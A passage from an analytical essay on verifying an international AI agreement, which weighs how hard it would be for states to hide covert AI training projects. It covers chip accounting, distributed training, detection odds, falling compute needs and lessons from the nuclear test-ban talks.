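| Hidden sites that observers cannot rule out now | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.05% to 0.5% of 20.2 million |
| Rough upper limit from chips with no known owner | About 1 million | 5% of 20.2 million |
| Covert project in the *AI 2040* branch | 500,000 | 0.25% of 200 million |
| Range in the scenario's supporting analysis | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% of 200 million |

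The scenario's covert project is five times as large as the biggest site that worries Koopmanschap and Barten, but it has a smaller share of the world's chips at the time. The share matters more if a rival fears that the other side will pull ahead. But if the rival fears a model that anyone could use to do great harm, the number of chips matters more, because that danger remains even though other countries have 400 times as many.

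### Why a hidden project might fall behind

The AI Futures Project is mainly worried about one side pulling ahead. In the scenario, about half of the world's chips, or 100 million H100-equivalents, are used for AI research. The covert project would need 200 years to do as many operations as those chips do in one year. The comparison is crude, because the covert project can copy better methods from everyone else. For that reason, the scenario's governments improve AI mostly by adding chips and hold back progress in methods.

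In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, assumes that the two governments can trace 98.5% of existing chips and that China uses the other 1.5% to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that China would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander concludes that the governments can tolerate some hidden chips, provided they finish what they want to do under the agreement within that decade.

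The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project succeeds in this scenario at less than 10%, and argues that cheating would therefore not be worth it. To succeed, the project must both stay hidden and make fast enough progress, so its chance of staying hidden could be much higher than 10%. The estimate also assumes audits and chip controls that no government has accepted.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. China would then gain from signing the agreement even if its secret project achieved nothing. This is a good reason not to judge a cheat's motives only by the project's chance of success, but the objection goes too far in treating cheating as a gain whatever happens. Exposure could end the agreement and lead America to resume AI development at full speed.

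### Is the necessary scale too large to hide?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers an American project to build superintelligence before China does. If both governments expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, China has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid an attack by concealing how close it was to success, but Katzke and Futerman think the scale of the work makes that "likely impossible". China could watch the project's energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers, and might even be able to steal the model despite American security.

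One reply is that the buildings and the power supply may already exist. A government could put the computers in a factory that has long drawn hundreds of megawatts, so analysts would see no new substation. This weakens the argument about energy and infrastructure but not the arguments about the supply chain and the researchers.

Other critics cite DeepSeek to suggest that a few hundred excellent researchers with a few thousand chips might be enough to build superintelligence. DeepSeek reported using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its V3 model, which 10,000 H100s could perform in less than ten days. V3 suggests that not every important AI project must be enormous, but it does not show that a small one could build superintelligence, which nobody had managed even with much larger clusters.

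Katzke and Futerman also move quickly from a project's size to its progress, but energy use and chip purchases are poor evidence of progress. Their discussion of espionage, including the leaks from the Manhattan Project, is therefore the best evidence for their conclusion.

Their example is American, and the argument applies only partly to China, because American power data, company reports and researchers' careers are much easier to follow from abroad than their Chinese equivalents. It is also not clear that a superintelligence project would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications", as they claim in arguing that countries could verify an agreement. Both use the same kinds of buildings, chips and engineers.

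The argument is strongest for a project that needs a large share of a country's chips. If China needed five million H100-equivalents when its factories made one million a year, it could hardly avoid taking chips from known companies or building conspicuous new plants. The argument is much weaker for a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, which China could take from its existing stock without changing any total that outsiders can measure well.

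### Splitting the work among many sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results so often that operators put them close together. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of a model for a while before the sites combine their changes, which greatly reduces the traffic between sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that such methods undercut the assumption that frontier training is visible as one concentrated, high-power site.

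Splitting a training run across sites wastes computing power, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and combining them loses some of what each has learned. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much across very small sites as in a single data centre. Each of those sites would be below the 16 H100-equivalents at which a proposed treaty would require registration. The penalty is smaller with larger sites. Scher and Thiergart assume an extra cost of only 30% in their example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and a state worried about satellites would have less reason than a company hiding from inspectors to use smaller sites than these.

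There is still little evidence for very large split runs. The biggest published run that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of 10^25. Rahman expects the methods to work at the scale of current regulatory limits, but is much less certain about their efficiency above 10^26 FLOP.

Splitting makes each site harder to notice but gives observers more sites to find. If each site has the same independent chance of discovery per year:

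chance that nobody finds any site = (1 − chance for one site)^(sites × years)

In the earlier invented example, satellites had a 40% chance of finding one large site. Replacing that site with 26 smaller ones, a number that allows for the 30% extra cost, lowers the state's risk only if each has less than about a 2% chance of discovery per year. At 5% each, the chance that satellites miss all of them is 26%, compared with 60% for the single large site. Using half as many sites for twice as long gives the same result, because the formula depends only on the number of sites multiplied by the number of years.

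However, finding one small site may not expose the project. Rahman thinks inspecting a site could produce evidence about the others, but accepts that a regulator might be unable to prove the site was part of a larger training run. A foreign analyst with only a satellite image would know even less.

Parshall's calculations show how much more a domestic inspector can do. About 235,000 American sites could host a group of 16 chips. If a covert project had placed such groups at 130 of them, inspectors who chose sites at random would need about 5,400 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

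1 − (1 − 130 ÷ 235,000)^5,400 ≈ 95%

Over a two-year training run, that is fewer than 3,000 visits a year, which a national regulator could manage. A rival government would need the other state's consent to make any of them.

Extra sites also need extra staff, which is why Rahman considers whistleblower programmes especially useful. Rahman rates their effectiveness as high against companies and other non-state groups but low against states. Splitting the work across sites therefore raises the risk of exposure by employees more for a company than for a state. A chip registry with location checks gets a high rating against non-state groups and a medium one against states.

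### When the same result needs fewer chips

Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate that Rahman uses for the present, then:

chips needed later = chips needed now ÷ 3^years

A result that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. Soon afterwards it would need fewer than 10,000, and the site's power draw could fall below about 10 MW, where public satellite searches start to become unreliable. If efficiency improved by 50% a year, the rate Rahman assumes under a strict agreement, the same decline would take nearly six years.

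*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the size of training runs and restricting both some AI research and research that undermines verification methods. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient today, but that advances in AI would make it less effective. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about a month while drawing only about 1.4 MW. Governments could not enforce such a limit by searching for buildings, so the plan depends on knowing where the chips are.

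Astral Codex Ten treats the fall in computing power needed to train a dangerous model as a deadline for any agreement between countries that don't trust each other. Once a university-sized computer is enough, anyone could hide one. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, a commenter suggested that if officials in Washington and Beijing both learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and kept it from everyone else, each government could use it on hidden chips without the other knowing.

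A fall in computing needs does not necessarily help a covert project overtake its rivals, because they can use the same improved methods on many more chips. The fall matters most if a certain level of AI ability is dangerous regardless of what others have. It would also matter if other countries had shut down their AI chips under an agreement. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be small next to 200 million operating openly, but it could be among the most powerful in the world if the rest were switched off.

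### Do rivals watch states more closely?

A rival intelligence service will watch a military laboratory more closely than an ordinary company, so the invented figures for the state may be too low. If closer scrutiny doubled every one of them, the state's chance of escaping detection for one year would fall from 33% to 5%, almost the same as the company's, and nearly the whole benefit of state backing would be lost.

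Extra scrutiny is unlikely to double all five figures, though. More analysts can examine more satellite images and more officers can try to recruit insiders, but neither makes a state-owned utility publish its meter readings. If scrutiny doubles only the figures for satellites and people, the state's chance of escaping detection is about 8%, still twice the company's.

An intelligence service also has to choose what to watch. China has more than a thousand known data centres, and its government can place secret work in any of them. Israel found Syria's reactor late partly because it had prioritised Iran. Scrutiny therefore helps a rival most once something has drawn its attention to a particular site or group of people.

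A rival that watches closely can also raise false alarms, and it may respond to a project that does not exist while a real one continues elsewhere.

### What secrecy costs the project

Measures that keep a project hidden can also make it slower and worse. Katzke and Futerman point out that cutting computers off from outside networks and intensely surveilling staff could discourage the best researchers from joining. Putting everything in one secure place would also let an enemy destroy more of the project in a single attack. Splitting it among many sites reduces that risk but brings back the drawbacks of distributed training.

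A delayed project quickly falls behind in a fast-moving field. If the computing used for leading models grows fourfold a year, a project that loses six months to clearances, disguised purchases or special construction will open with half the computing it needs to match the leaders. Better methods developed in secret might make up for the shortfall, but a small group of cleared researchers has fewer colleagues to learn from and fewer users to find faults in its models.

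Suppliers are another constraint. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what the United States would need to protect a national AI project from spies and sabotage, including its buildings, energy supply, hardware, software and staff. It warns that bringing supply chains home would take years. The paper is mostly about security, and a country could protect a project without hiding its existence. A covert project needs much of the same protection and must also keep suppliers from learning what they are supplying.

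A wealthy state can afford inefficient chips, idle equipment and a threefold increase in the cost of training. It has more trouble making up lost time or persuading a particular researcher to accept years of surveillance. These drawbacks make secrecy less attractive for a race against competitors that work openly than for a narrower purpose, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, where a somewhat weaker model might be enough.

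Successful secrecy also carries a strategic risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival may copy a project and keep up if it can spy on it, but may attack out of fear if it can't. The danger of attack is greatest when the rival knows that a project exists but not how advanced it is, which is the kind of partial secrecy states achieve most easily.

### How much doubt can a rival accept?

No detection system will reduce the chance of a hidden project to zero, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. In 1958 scientists from both blocs meeting in Geneva outlined a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect explosions. Small underground explosions were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so the Americans also wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 they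 were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose seven at random. They would have a 7% chance of inspecting any one secret test and a 52% chance of inspecting at least one in a series of ten. With three inspections a year, those chances would fall to 3% and 26%. Neither number of inspections would make detection certain, and the argument was partly about how many secret tests a cheating state would need to make a military difference.

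The two sides never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect explosions from outside. The treaty left underground tests legal. In June, President Kennedy had argued that no treaty could give absolute security against deception, but that a good one could be safer than an uncontrolled arms race.

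AI negotiators could similarly limit only what each side can detect, for example by restricting very large clusters and leaving small ones alone. But a limit on clusters would cover less and less of what matters as training methods improved, whereas better physics did not make underground tests easier to hide each year after 1963. A bomb programme also usually needs many tests, each of which might be detected, while an AI project might need only one successful training run. However, that run lasts for months, so rivals have more time to detect it than they have with an explosion.

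Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, offered a more practical standard in 1988. He told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. If *AI 2040*'s calculations are right, verification that missed 1.5% of the chips would meet that standard, because a cheating state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It would no longer do so if a new method let those chips produce a decisive model in six months.

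Parshall calls the choice of a detection goal "largely a political decision" and thinks it should depend on how a potential cheat sees the risks and rewards. A state that cares only about the expected result would cheat if:

chance of escape × gain from success > chance of discovery × cost of being caught

If a state has a 10% chance of escaping detection, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the penalty for being caught. With a 33% chance, twice the penalty is enough. A rival can deter cheating by detecting more of it or by increasing the penalty. But a government that believes superintelligence would decide its survival may think the gain is almost unlimited, in which case even a very high chance of detection might not deter it.

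### Counting before there is an agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to keep their own means of checking, because each side would judge the remaining doubt for itself. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies in their proposed coalition would share the work of locating chips. The agreement would support the two countries' separate efforts, so neither would have to rely entirely on inspectors or on the other's declarations.

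Intelligence agencies could start part of this work without an agreement. They could record which data centres expand or change hands and do their own chip accounting, although that method is weak for chips that a state makes and uses itself. Staff who understood semiconductor factories and power networks would be as important as new satellites.

Tracking a state's chips early matters because the state can hide them before it signs an agreement. In *AI 2040*'s supporting analysis, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if an agreement puts all new chips under control, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only when the agreement begins. An agency that had tracked chips for several years could compare a state's first declaration with its own records. An agency that started only when talks began would have to reconstruct those years from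 purchases, buildings and staff that the other government had had time to disguise.
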